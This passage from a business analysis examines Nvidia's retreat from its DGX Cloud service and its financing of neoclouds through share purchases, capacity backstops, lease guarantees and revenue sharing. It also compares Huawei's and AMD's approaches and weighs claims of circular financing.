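| Always rented, at $11,000 | $126,000 | −$144,000 | $81,000 |

The last column adds the $225,000 that Nvidia makes on the server at a 75% gross margin. Nvidia should count this money only if the cloud company would not otherwise have bought the server. In 2023 cloud companies were buying every H100 they could get, so Nvidia would have made this money anyway, and it did not offset any loss on renting.

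When Nvidia sells a server outright, it gets paid within a couple of months, and the buyer bears the risk of idle machines and falling prices. Under the leaseback, Nvidia took on both risks for several years.

In return, Nvidia got the customers. The Decoder pointed out in 2023 that the clouds lost no revenue, since Nvidia paid them for the servers, but that is true only of servers they could not have rented out for more themselves. In the example, a cloud company that found its own customers at $15,000 a month would make $270,000, more than twice what it gets from Nvidia. It would also know who those customers were and could sell them storage and databases. According to DCD, Nvidia has claimed that a cloud company takes in five dollars over four years for every dollar it spends on GPUs. A cloud company that believed this had little reason to hand the business over to Nvidia.

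### Amazon holds out

Microsoft, Google and Oracle accepted Nvidia's proposal, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) turned it down. As the largest cloud company, AWS had the most to lose. Cloud computing brought Amazon more than 60% of its operating income in early 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Nvidia Ruffles Tech Giants With Move Into Cloud Computing* (2025).

AWS changed its mind at the end of 2023. The Information reported that it agreed to host DGX Cloud and said at the same time that it would be the first cloud to offer Nvidia's new GH200 chips connected by Nvidia's own network. It is not publicly known whether one was a condition of the other. The planned machine would have 16,384 GPUs connected by Amazon's networking equipment, and Nvidia said from the start that its own researchers would use it.

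The clouds cooperated without much enthusiasm. DCD noted in 2024 that none of them advertised DGX Cloud on its website. Alexis Black Bjorlin, who ran the service for Nvidia, told DCD that it was a "deep partnership" and rejected the suggestion that it was a Trojan horse. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Journal that the clouds had needed something to offer when demand for AI took off and their own services weren't ready. By 2025 those services had improved, and the clouds needed Nvidia's less.

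Nvidia's multi-year commitments to rent capacity from cloud companies grew from $3.5 billion in January 2024 to $10.9 billion a year later, largely to support DGX Cloud. They came to about $13 billion by the time of the retreat, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research as demand stays*, which named Amgen and the software company ServiceNow as DGX Cloud customers. Analysts at the bank UBS had estimated in 2023 that the service could one day bring in more than $10 billion a year. Nvidia never published DGX Cloud's revenue, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to that figure.

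### The retreat

In 2025 AWS cut its prices for H100s and A100s by up to 45%. The last row of the table shows a cut of that size. If Nvidia had matched it, the price in the example would have fallen from $20,000 to $11,000, which is less than the rent Nvidia owes, so it would have lost money even on a fully booked server.

That September, The Information reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that Nvidia was making less effort to attract businesses to DGX Cloud and would mainly use it for its own researchers. Insiders said demand had stayed low, partly because of the price. Nvidia denied any change of plan, and Bjorlin said DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep growing.

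Both accounts may well be accurate, because a service can be fully booked by its owner's staff. Nvidia's financial results fit this reading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud* reported that in its results for the quarter to July 2025, the company stopped linking its cloud commitments to DGX Cloud. Nvidia had lost interest in reselling computing capacity, but its commitments to rent it kept growing. They reached $26 billion that October, about twice the figure three months earlier, and $29 billion by July 2026.

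In December 2025 Nvidia moved the DGX Cloud team into its engineering organisation under Dwight Diercks, who oversees software. The team's work now includes developing AI models and testing new GPUs before and after manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort to make its own public*. Nvidia also gave Bjorlin a different job, according to internal memos described in Telecomlive's *Nvidia may have just admitted that it cannot take Amazon, Google and*.

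Nvidia now calls DGX Cloud its "internal cloud environment". The company trains its Nemotron models there, on machines rented from large cloud providers and neoclouds, and turns what its engineers learn into free software for companies that run AI data centres. The shift to internal use was gradual, and Nvidia's website still had terms for outside customers in July 2026.

### Why Nvidia gave up

The high price is the best explanation for why customers stayed away from DGX Cloud. In 2023 a company that couldn't get H100s anywhere else might pay $6 an hour for one, but by 2025 it could rent the same chip for less from the company that already stored its data. Price is a weaker explanation for why Nvidia hasn't tried again, because GPUs are scarce once more. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that supply had "gone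 to zero" by September 2026. If DGX Cloud had needed only a shortage to succeed, that would have been the time to bring it back.

Tom's Hardware also blamed the split in responsibility for support between Nvidia and its hosts. When a training run stopped, the fault might lie in Nvidia's software or in the host's network, and the customer had contracts with both. The service also differed between hosts, since AWS used its own network while Oracle planned to use Nvidia's InfiniBand for the next generation of chips. These problems must have made DGX Cloud harder to run and use, but they existed from the start, and Nvidia could have afforded more support staff if it had thought the business worth the trouble.

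Commentators favor conflict with customers as the explanation. AWS, Microsoft and Google buy far more from Nvidia than DGX Cloud could ever have earned, and all three have their own chips to promote. Still, there is no public evidence that any of them cut an order because of DGX Cloud, and they had tolerated it for two years. The conflict probably mattered most because it limited Nvidia's ability to cut DGX Cloud's prices. To win customers back, Nvidia would have had to undercut the companies that hosted its servers and bought most of its chips, using capacity it rented from them.

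Nvidia also had a better use for the machines. Its own model development was growing quickly, and its researchers couldn't use the GPUs it rented to Amgen. Unlike the other theories, this explains why Nvidia more than doubled its commitments to rent capacity from others after it stopped looking for customers for its own machines. Leasing capacity also helps Nvidia's partners, because a company with Nvidia as a tenant can borrow more easily to buy more of its chips. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 18,000 GPUs for $1.5 billion over four years, reportedly from the neocloud Lambda.

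### Lepton, a marketplace instead of a cloud

In April 2025, while DGX Cloud was still looking for customers, Nvidia bought Lepton AI, a start-up that resold GPU capacity from other companies' clouds. Lepton's co-founder, Yangqing Jia, had created the Caffe framework. Shih (2025), in *NVIDIA adds marketplace capabilities to DGX Cloud through Lepton acquisition*, saw the purchase as a way for Nvidia to build up its sales through service providers.

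Nvidia announced DGX Cloud Lepton in May 2025. The first ten partners listed in insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) included CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale, but no hyperscaler. AWS and Microsoft joined in June, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia adds AWS, Microsoft Azure to DGX Cloud Lepton marketplace*, but Google did not.

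Lepton gives developers access to many clouds through one website. They choose GPUs by region, price and speed, then start a training job or put a model into service, following the same steps whichever company owns the machines. Lepton's software also checks the GPUs continuously and keeps jobs away from faulty ones, according to NVIDIA's introduction for developers. The first version did less than originally planned, managing only GPUs that a customer already owned or had rented. On-demand access was to come later, according to ABI Research's *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost to the Burgeoning European Neocloud*.

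Lepton differs from DGX Cloud mainly in that the partner, not Nvidia, bears the risk of idle servers. Nvidia signs no lease, so the partner also sets its own price. Nvidia would give up the profit from reselling, but it would still deal directly with developers and could show them its software first.

Neoclouds have reasons to be nervous about this. If every cloud looks the same on the screen, customers will tend to choose the cheapest. That price competition would benefit the chip vendor at the clouds' expense, as in the earlier example of successive markups. Nvidia, which decides who gets its newest chips and owns shares in some of the clouds, could also see which clouds had spare capacity and what they charged for it.

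How much a neocloud should worry depends on its size and reputation. Nanos and colleagues count 323 GPU cloud providers, only 19 of which earned one of their medals, and they found that Nebius consistently charges more than its competitors. Nebius would have something to lose if customers came to see it as one supplier among hundreds. A small, unknown cloud might welcome the introduction, especially since Nvidia's tests would reassure customers who had never heard of it.

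So far the fear looks premature. In January 2026 Nvidia removed the details of Lepton's early-access programme from its introduction. The product page was still up in July, but its suggested next steps were other Nvidia products. Jia had left by then, about 14 months after the sale. SemiAnalysis attributed his departure partly to Nvidia's dropping a promise to make Lepton's core software open source, according to Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*. It also said that Nvidia had put engineers to work on the interface when the harder problem was letting customers who don't trust one another share the same GPUs safely. The shortage probably weakened demand for Lepton too, because clouds that have sold all their capacity don't need a marketplace to find buyers.

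### Intel's trial room

Intel opened its Developer Cloud to all customers in September 2023 and later renamed it Tiber AI Cloud. The service let programmers try Gaudi accelerators and new server processors, sometimes before Intel sold them widely. Few large clouds offered the Gaudi 2, so many programmers had no other easy way to test one.

The service had a few paying users, such as the AI company Seekr, but it was too small to worry the cloud companies that buy Intel's server processors or to rescue Gaudi. Intel said in October 2024 that it would miss its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales that year, and then chief executive Pat Gelsinger partly blamed software that was hard to use. A trial service helps the vendor's engineers by letting users discover software problems sooner, but it doesn't sell chips.

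### What Huawei has that Nvidia lacked

Huawei runs China's second-largest cloud, with 18% of the market in early 2025 to Alibaba's 33%, according to the research firm Canalys. Huawei installs its CloudMatrix 384 systems in its own data centres and rents them out, and it sells similar equipment to others. In February 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese start-up that hosts models, began offering DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

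Huawei found it much easier to sell its chips through its own cloud because it had built the cloud first. It set up its cloud division in 2017, two years before it released the Ascend 910, its first big chip for training AI models. By then it already had data centres and thousands of business customers with files and programs in its cloud, so it didn't have to rent space from a competitor or persuade customers to open an account with a second provider. Nvidia had the best chips in the world when it entered the cloud business, but almost nothing else that a cloud needs.

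Huawei also put fewer chip sales at risk by running its own cloud. Its cloud was already competing with Alibaba's and Tencent's before it had an AI chip to offer them, and much of the demand for Ascend comes from state-owned telephone companies, local governments and other public bodies. US export controls and Chinese policy both protect part of that demand. In late 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Customers unhappy with Huawei have fewer alternatives than those unhappy with Nvidia, who can consider TPUs or AMD GPUs.

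Renting also spares customers two drawbacks of Huawei's Ascend chips. Anyone who buys a CloudMatrix has to power a machine that uses far more electricity than Nvidia's equivalent, and needs programmers who know Huawei's software. Huawei handles both problems for customers who rent the machine or buy tokens from a model running on it. Nvidia's customers need this help less, since most of their programmers already know CUDA.

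Huawei's employees own the company, so no stock-market investors watch its gross margin every quarter. Cloud computing brought in 38.5 billion yuan in 2024, less than 5% of its revenue, and Huawei doesn't disclose how much of this came from Ascend chips or whether those chips were profitable. It can afford to treat the cloud as a way to get its chips used, much as Cerebras and Groq did with their token services, and it is a far larger company than either.

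Even so, Huawei has faced the same conflict as Nvidia. In 2025 The Information reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had placed no large orders for Ascend chips, partly because they regard Huawei as a competitor. All three run their own clouds, and Alibaba also designs AI chips. Overheating and the difficulty of switching from CUDA were other reasons, so it is hard to say how many sales Huawei has lost because of its cloud.

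## How does Nvidia share in cloud revenue without running the cloud?

Nvidia has mostly stopped renting out computing under its own name, but it still wants some of what other companies earn from it. It therefore supports neoclouds that own and run the machines. It buys their shares, promises to rent capacity they can't sell, guarantees their leases and, in its newest deals, takes part of the rent their customers pay. Many neoclouds accept these deals because no bank would otherwise lend them the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

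### What a bank wants to see

Suppose a neocloud wants to build a $100 million cluster and asks a bank to lend it $75 million over five years. At 5.9% interest, it will owe the bank about $17.8 million a year. If Meta has signed a take-or-pay contract, which obliges Meta to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, the neocloud may count on $25 million a year after running costs. Without the contract, it might make $40 million in the first year, when short-term rental prices are high, and $12 million in the fourth, when customers have moved to newer chips. The neocloud's owners may want to take that risk because they keep the profits of a good year, but the bank earns only its interest and may not be repaid in a bad year. It could seize the chips, but it would have to sell them when their value was low.

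Lenders typically make these loans for 70% to 80% of the equipment's value and want the cluster to bring in at least 1.3 times the payments due each year, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026). Meta's contract in the example gives a ratio of 1.4, so the loan would meet that minimum.

Such a contract lets CoreWeave borrow at a much lower interest rate. Its ordinary five-year bonds yield about 10%, but it paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta. Meta's own bonds yielded about 5%, so lenders charged less than one extra percentage point for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. Nishball and colleagues estimated that paying 10% instead of 5.6% would cut a typical neocloud's pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%.

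A new neocloud also has to persuade several parties at once. The lender wants to see a customer, the customer wants proof that the neocloud can pay for the chips, and the owner of the data centre wants both. The easiest way to satisfy them all is to rent everything to a hyperscaler or a leading lab for five years, which leaves little capacity for anyone else. According to Nishball and colleagues, companies that host other people's models refuse to sign for more than a year. The few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July sometimes wanted all the rent in advance. The lenders' caution therefore steers Nvidia's chips towards the large buyers that Nvidia wants to depend on less.

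### Buying shares

If a bank lends 75% of the cost of a cluster, somebody else has to put up the other 25%. If Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud, the neocloud can in principle borrow $6 billion and spend $8 billion. Huang estimates that about two-thirds of the cost of a new data centre can go to Nvidia, which would mean more than $5 billion in sales.

Nvidia has made several investments of about $2 billion. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each, and agreed in March to invest the same amount in Nebius. A year earlier, it had helped rescue CoreWeave's stock market listing by ordering $250 million of shares when other investors were hesitant.

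Shares give Nvidia only an indirect interest in a cloud's revenue. Fast-growing neoclouds spend their cash on more equipment instead of paying dividends, so Nvidia profits mainly if the share price rises. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) reported $12.5 billion in unrealised gains on listed shares for the half-year. It also received warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) from listed companies it did not name, and valued the warrants at $824 million.

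Nvidia's largest investments have been in AI labs. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. In November 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised at the same time to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud.

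By July 2026 Nvidia's shareholdings had reached about $99 billion. They included stakes in companies that buy its chips and in suppliers and partners such as Nokia and Synopsys, although *Huang* (Dina, 2026) described the total as shares in companies that buy the chips.

### Renting what the cloud can't sell

The simplest way for Nvidia to help a neocloud borrow is to become its customer, as it reportedly did with Lambda in 2025. Nvidia agreed to pay $1.5 billion, including $1.3 billion to rent 10,000 GPUs for four years, or about $3.70 per GPU per hour. Nvidia's researchers use these GPUs.

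The agreement CoreWeave disclosed that September, with an initial value of $6.3 billion, works more like insurance. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers, so Nvidia may pay nothing if CoreWeave rents out everything.

This kind of promise is called a backstop, and Nvidia has since made similar ones to other neoclouds. In July 2026 it had $36 billion of these commitments, separate from the $29 billion for computing that its own researchers need. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and sells Nvidia the use of it. Whenever the neocloud finds a customer willing to pay more, it can take the capacity back without asking Nvidia, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks accordingly.

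### Standing behind the lease

Many neoclouds rent their buildings, and a landlord who borrows to build a data centre wants a tenant with a good credit rating. In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia guaranteed one partner's lease for up to $860 million. By January 2026 it had guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for several neoclouds. The guarantees shrink as the tenants pay their rent over five to seven years, and the tenants have set aside $712 million that would cover some of Nvidia's losses. Google has given similar guarantees for sites that house its TPUs.

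Nvidia has also signed some leases itself for data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies, committing $20 billion over about fifteen years. This is riskier than guaranteeing another company's lease, because a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults, while Nvidia owes the rent as the tenant until it finds a replacement.

The largest guarantee, $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centre, backs a lab instead of a neocloud. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building the campus in Pike County. The guarantee covers only parts of the rent and electricity bills, and it ends if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. It takes effect in nine phases as OpenAI's leases begin, with the first expected in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. In return, Nvidia got its near-exclusive right to equip the site.

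The original plan was larger. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described negotiations over a 10-gigawatt campus and a further $350 billion to finance the chips. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that by late August Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion. The final agreement covers only 4.25 gigawatts of the campus, so Nvidia is guaranteeing about $25 billion per gigawatt, as in the original plan. Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate.

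### A floor under the rent and a share above it

In July 2026 Nvidia announced a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" for neoclouds, with Sharon AI and Firmus among the first to use it. Nvidia sells these companies the equipment and takes a share of what they earn from renting it out. In return, it promises to rent the machines itself at an agreed price if nobody else will. Sharon AI plans to install up to 40,000 GPUs in Australia. Firmus, an Australian company, is building a campus for up to 170,000 GPUs on the Indonesian island of Batam.

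Nishball and colleagues give an example of such a deal. In its first year, a neocloud rents out GPUs for $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia's backstop price is $3.68. The neocloud keeps everything up to the backstop, and Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23. That leaves the neocloud with $5.52.

If rents in this example fall to $2.50 an hour, the neocloud can sell its capacity to Nvidia for $3.68 instead. Nvidia then holds computing worth $1.18 an hour less than it paid. If it has no use for the machines, it loses the full $3.68.

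| Rent customers will pay, per GPU per hour | The neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | $0 |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |
| Nothing | $3.68 | −$3.68 |

The terms in the last two rows make the loan possible. Lenders set the size of the loan so that the neocloud could still make its payments if it had to rent everything to Nvidia. Nvidia's credit rating is close to the highest possible, so lenders have little reason to doubt that it would pay.

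The backstop protects the lender much better than it protects the neocloud's owners. In the SemiAnalysis model, a neocloud that rents out its GPUs a year at a time earns an annual return of 25.4% with the backstop. If it had to use the backstop throughout, its return would be about zero or slightly negative. Without a backstop, the same rents would give it 40.7%, since it would share nothing with Nvidia, but few neoclouds can borrow that way, and the others would have no cluster without the backstop.

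Nvidia and its partners have not published the real terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* found that Sharon AI had disclosed that its agreement lasts six years and covers 72 megawatts, but not how it would split the revenue. The 40% share is therefore an assumption. The backstop in Nishball and colleagues' illustration falls over time and averages $2.36 over six years, but they expect most neoclouds to get a higher one.

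SemiAnalysis benefits if more banks start lending to neoclouds, because it sells lenders a GPU price index, a financial model and advice on which neoclouds to trust. Its article on the backstop advertises all three. Its arithmetic is easy to check, but its forecast that AI companies will owe more than $7 trillion by 2029 deserves more suspicion.

### What Nvidia stands to gain or lose

Scaling the illustration up to the size of Sharon AI's project shows why Nvidia would offer such terms. Nvidia gives a figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for its Blackwell generation, so 72 megawatts of equipment would sell for about $1.8 billion and bring Nvidia a gross profit of about $1.35 billion. Nishball and colleagues calculated that Nvidia would receive an average of 18% of the rent over six years. For 40,000 GPUs running continuously, this comes to roughly $1.6 billion. Nvidia's share of the rent could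 therefore exceed its gross profit on the equipment, without Nvidia owning or running the machines.

If the project failed completely and the backstop covered every GPU, Nvidia would have to pay about $5 billion over the six years, but it would get the use of the machines in return. It could lose an average of 64 cents on each hour of computing before using up its profit on the sale. Ignoring interest, Nvidia would therefore come out ahead as long as the computing was worth at least $1.72 an hour to it on average.

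As with Nvidia's other financing, this comparison makes the deal look better than it is if another customer would have paid cash for the chips. It also treats each project separately, but a general fall in rents would probably trigger all of Nvidia's backstops at once.

Sharing revenue also weakens a neocloud's incentive to improve its service. Suppose better technical support would cost 8 cents per hour and let the neocloud charge 10 cents more. The support would be profitable if the neocloud kept all the revenue, but if Nvidia took 40% of the increase, the neocloud would keep only 6 cents and lose money. Some neoclouds have other claims on their income too. Sharon AI already had an agreement to share revenue with the investment firm Digital Alpha in return for up to $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

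### How much has Nvidia promised?

In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gave the figure that most people have since repeated. The headline is misleading because the total also covers "other large customers", according to Dina's summary of the article. Nvidia's report shows where most of the total comes from.

| Promise | Maximum, August 2026 | Main beneficiary | When Nvidia would pay |
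|---|---|---|---|
| Renting capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | Neoclouds | If no other customer takes the capacity |
| Leases signed for other companies | $20 billion | Not named | Until another company takes over the lease |
| Lease guarantees for neoclouds | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds | If the tenant defaults |
| Guarantees for the Ohio site | $105 billion | OpenAI | If OpenAI defaults on certain payments |
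| Total | $164.5 billion | | |

The Information also counted more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest directly in AI clouds, which brings the total above $170 billion. Without the Ohio site, about $67 billion remains for neoclouds and whoever takes over the leases. The Ohio site accounts for 97% of the $108.5 billion in guarantees in the table.

Nvidia's guarantees totaled $118 billion, up $9.5 billion, when it published its October-quarter results, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The chief financial officer's commentary on those results also lists $102 billion of lease and cloud commitments. Adding either figure to the $170 billion would double-count, since The Information had already counted most of the guarantees and some of the commitments.

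Adding $118 billion and $102 billion would also overstate Nvidia's likely loss. Nvidia can support a single data centre twice, by guaranteeing the lease on the building and promising to rent the machines inside it, and the guarantees are maximum amounts that it would owe only if its partners defaulted. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) notes that the guarantees take effect gradually as builders finish the sites. Nvidia had paid nothing under them by Oct. 25, but the largest doesn't begin for more than a year.

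Nvidia could afford large losses on these guarantees. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so two quarters' profit would cover every guarantee in full. Because OpenAI's leases run for 20 years, a default would cost Nvidia at most a few billion dollars a year for the Ohio site. Losing OpenAI's orders for new chips would hurt Nvidia far more.

### Is the money going round in a circle?

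The accusation of circular financing applies most clearly to Nvidia's investments in labs. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money renting computers from a neocloud. If the neocloud uses $7 billion of that money to buy Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia reports $7 billion of revenue that came from its own investment.

The transaction can be legitimate, because Nvidia gets a stake in the lab for its money. If the shares are worth $10 billion, Nvidia has made an ordinary investment and an ordinary sale. If they are worth only $6 billion, it has in effect given its customer a $4 billion discount while reporting the full price as revenue. The argument about circular financing depends largely on what the labs are worth, which is hard to judge from the outside. The price set by other investors is a poor guide, because some of them also have business ties to the labs.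 Of the $110 billion in the funding round that Nvidia joined, OpenAI got $50 billion from Amazon, which also sells it computing, and $30 billion from SoftBank, whose affiliate is building the Ohio campus.

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much of its investment could return as chip sales. In the half-year to July 2026 it spent $42.4 billion on shares, equal to 24% of its revenue, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. The amount that returned must have been much less, since some went to companies that buy few chips, and the labs also spend on salaries, electricity and other companies' processors. Kress estimated in November that the major labs would account for about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reports, and they have other sources of money. So circular financing can't explain most of Nvidia's sales, but it could explain a meaningful part of their growth.

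Some critics also point to customers taking longer to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated that Nvidia's average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60 and saw this as a way to fund buyers other than the hyperscalers. That explanation seems doubtful because most neoclouds lack the investment-grade credit ratings that Nvidia says it requires when it gives customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres.

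On the August call, Kress insisted that the labs' demand was real and Nvidia's risk limited, and she also defended the deals with neoclouds, as Gerut (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. She said that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits", that Nvidia was not making loans, and that it gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through its share of the rent.

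Kress was right that Nvidia isn't lending the money, unlike the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, which lent its customers billions of dollars before the crash of the early 2000s. Her claim about independent capital is weaker. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders start by assessing these loans as if a hyperscaler backed them, but use Nvidia's credit rating instead. They mostly judge whether Nvidia will keep its promise, although more careful lenders also examine the neocloud's management and customers. Without Nvidia's backstop, banks would not accept many of these deals on their merits.

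Investors have also disagreed with Kress about the risk. In July, newspaper reports of the talks over a $250 billion guarantee raised the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years from about $40,000 to $82,000, according to figures from the investment manager Bill Birmingham that Gerut cites. Birmingham estimated that Nvidia's shares lost $250 billion in value in response. Nvidia had not yet given the guarantee, and even the higher insurance cost reflected only a small chance of default.

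### The neoclouds' bad October

In October 2026, neoclouds' shares and bonds fell as investors worried about how much the companies had borrowed. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many of them the market, and Nvidia, could support. Firmus, one of Nvidia's first two revenue-sharing partners, dropped its plan to list on the Australian stock exchange, where it had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, said Firmus had a compelling story but not a compelling valuation, according to Dina.

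The failed listing gives some support to both Kress and the critics. Investors judged Firmus on its own merits and turned it down even though Nvidia was a shareholder and partner. But The Information then reported that Nvidia was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more in Firmus. If Nvidia provides the money whenever outside investors refuse a neocloud's price, those investors no longer limit how much the neocloud can spend on chips.

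Investors were more worried about debt and the price of neoclouds' shares than about a lack of customers, which doesn't seem to have caused the trouble. SemiAnalysis had reported weeks earlier that there were no spare GPUs to rent, and Huang told CNBC in October that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". This supports Kress's view that people really want the computing. But whether a neocloud can repay a five-year loan depends on what its GPUs will earn after newer ones arrive, and high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of that.

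Nvidia's results don't answer the question either, because customers had ordered most of the chips it sold in the October quarter long before investors lost confidence. If neoclouds can no longer borrow, Nvidia will see the effect first in orders for 2027. But it has raised its growth forecast, which suggests that it doesn't expect this to happen.

Nvidia became more careful about its financing. In November Kress told analysts that the company was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help. She also said the guarantee for OpenAI applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) presented this as new, but Kress denied that the policy had changed, and Nvidia had disclosed in August that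 each part of the guarantee would generally begin with the lease it covered. The greater change may be in who makes the decisions. Technopolis News cites reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's deals and personally cut the guarantee for OpenAI.

Nvidia's caution could hurt the weaker neoclouds. Nishball and colleagues compared Nvidia to a central bank, which lends when others won't, until private lenders are willing to lend again. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia can't create money, and it depends on sales to the companies it supports. It would have the most reason to protect its cash during an AI slump, when the neoclouds would need that cash most.

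### What AMD offers

AMD supports its cloud customers in similar ways, but on a much smaller scale. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that AMD was renting back some of the GPUs it had sold to clouds, including Oracle and DigitalOcean. AMD has also invested in the neoclouds TensorWave and Vultr. In February 2026 The Information reported that AMD had backed a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs for Crusoe, another neocloud, to buy AMD's chips. If Crusoe can't find customers for them, AMD will rent them itself. This kind of guarantee is arguably more valuable to a neocloud that buys from AMD than to one that buys from Nvidia, since fewer customers know how to use AMD's chips and a bank would find them harder to resell.

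AMD has used a different method to win the largest buyers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gets the right to buy the shares in stages, as it takes delivery of the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in February 2026, also for 6 gigawatts and up to 160 million shares.

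Nvidia pays cash for a stake in OpenAI, while AMD gives OpenAI shares in AMD. Nvidia's shareholders lose money if OpenAI fails. AMD's shareholders give up the most if the deal succeeds, because OpenAI receives all the shares only if it buys a great many chips and AMD's share price rises. Using shares also means AMD doesn't need to raise tens of billions of dollars in cash, which would be hard for it.

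AMD's method also makes the discount easier to see. When a company gives a customer shares in return for orders, US accounting rules treat the shares as a price cut, so AMD has to subtract their value at the time of the agreement from its reported revenue. Nvidia reports the full price of its chips because it is supposed to have paid a fair price for its shares in OpenAI. But AMD's deal can be circular too, because OpenAI could sell its AMD shares and spend the money on AMD's GPUs. The investors who bought the shares would then be helping to pay for OpenAI's computers.

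## Do customers turn into rivals?

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia in the October quarter, or about $240 billion a year at that rate. If Nvidia's moves into the cloud business reduced those sales by 1%, it would lose about $2.4 billion of revenue a year and, at its overall non-GAAP gross margin of 74.9%, $1.8 billion of gross profit. A cloud business with a 25% gross margin would need $7.2 billion of annual revenue to replace that profit. By comparison, CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had revenue of about $5.1 billion in 2025.

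| Share of hyperscale sales lost | Revenue lost per year | Gross profit lost | Cloud revenue needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1% | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 5% | $12.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $36.0 billion |
| 10% | $24.0 billion | $18.0 billion | $72.0 billion |

The 25% margin is a guess between the 14% that Oracle reportedly earned on renting out Nvidia servers and the 30% to 40% it hopes to earn. At 14%, Nvidia would need $12.9 billion of cloud revenue to make up for losing 1% of its hyperscale sales, and at 35% it would need $5.1 billion. The potential loss is also growing quickly. S&P Global (2026) put hyperscale sales at $48.7 billion in the July quarter, when losing 1% would have cost about $1.5 billion a year. UBS once thought DGX Cloud could bring in $10 billion a year. At a 25% margin, losing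 1.4% of today's hyperscale sales would cancel out the profit on that revenue.

These calculations assume that hyperscalers' orders earn Nvidia its average margin, although such large buyers probably get discounts. They also assume that the cloud business wins no new chip sales and, most importantly, that nobody else wants the chips a hyperscaler turns down. That last assumption is currently false, since Huang said in Nvidia (2025) that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and Kress expects supply to stay short until at least January 2028. During the shortage, an offended hyperscaler that cut its orders would mostly free up chips for other buyers. Nvidia would lose sales later if the hyperscaler finished its own chip during the shortage and didn't come back.

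### When the reseller gains

Economists call it supplier encroachment when a supplier starts selling directly to its customers' customers. *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment* (Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington, 2007) showed that the reseller can gain from the new competition, even if the supplier's entry brings no savings and its product is no different.

The earlier example had one chip vendor and one cloud company. Users want 100 − P units at a price of P, and the vendor charges 60 for a chip that costs 20 to make. Now suppose the vendor can also rent out chips, but at an extra cost of c per unit because it is worse at running a cloud. The vendor sets the chip price, the cloud company orders its chips, and the vendor then decides how many to rent out.

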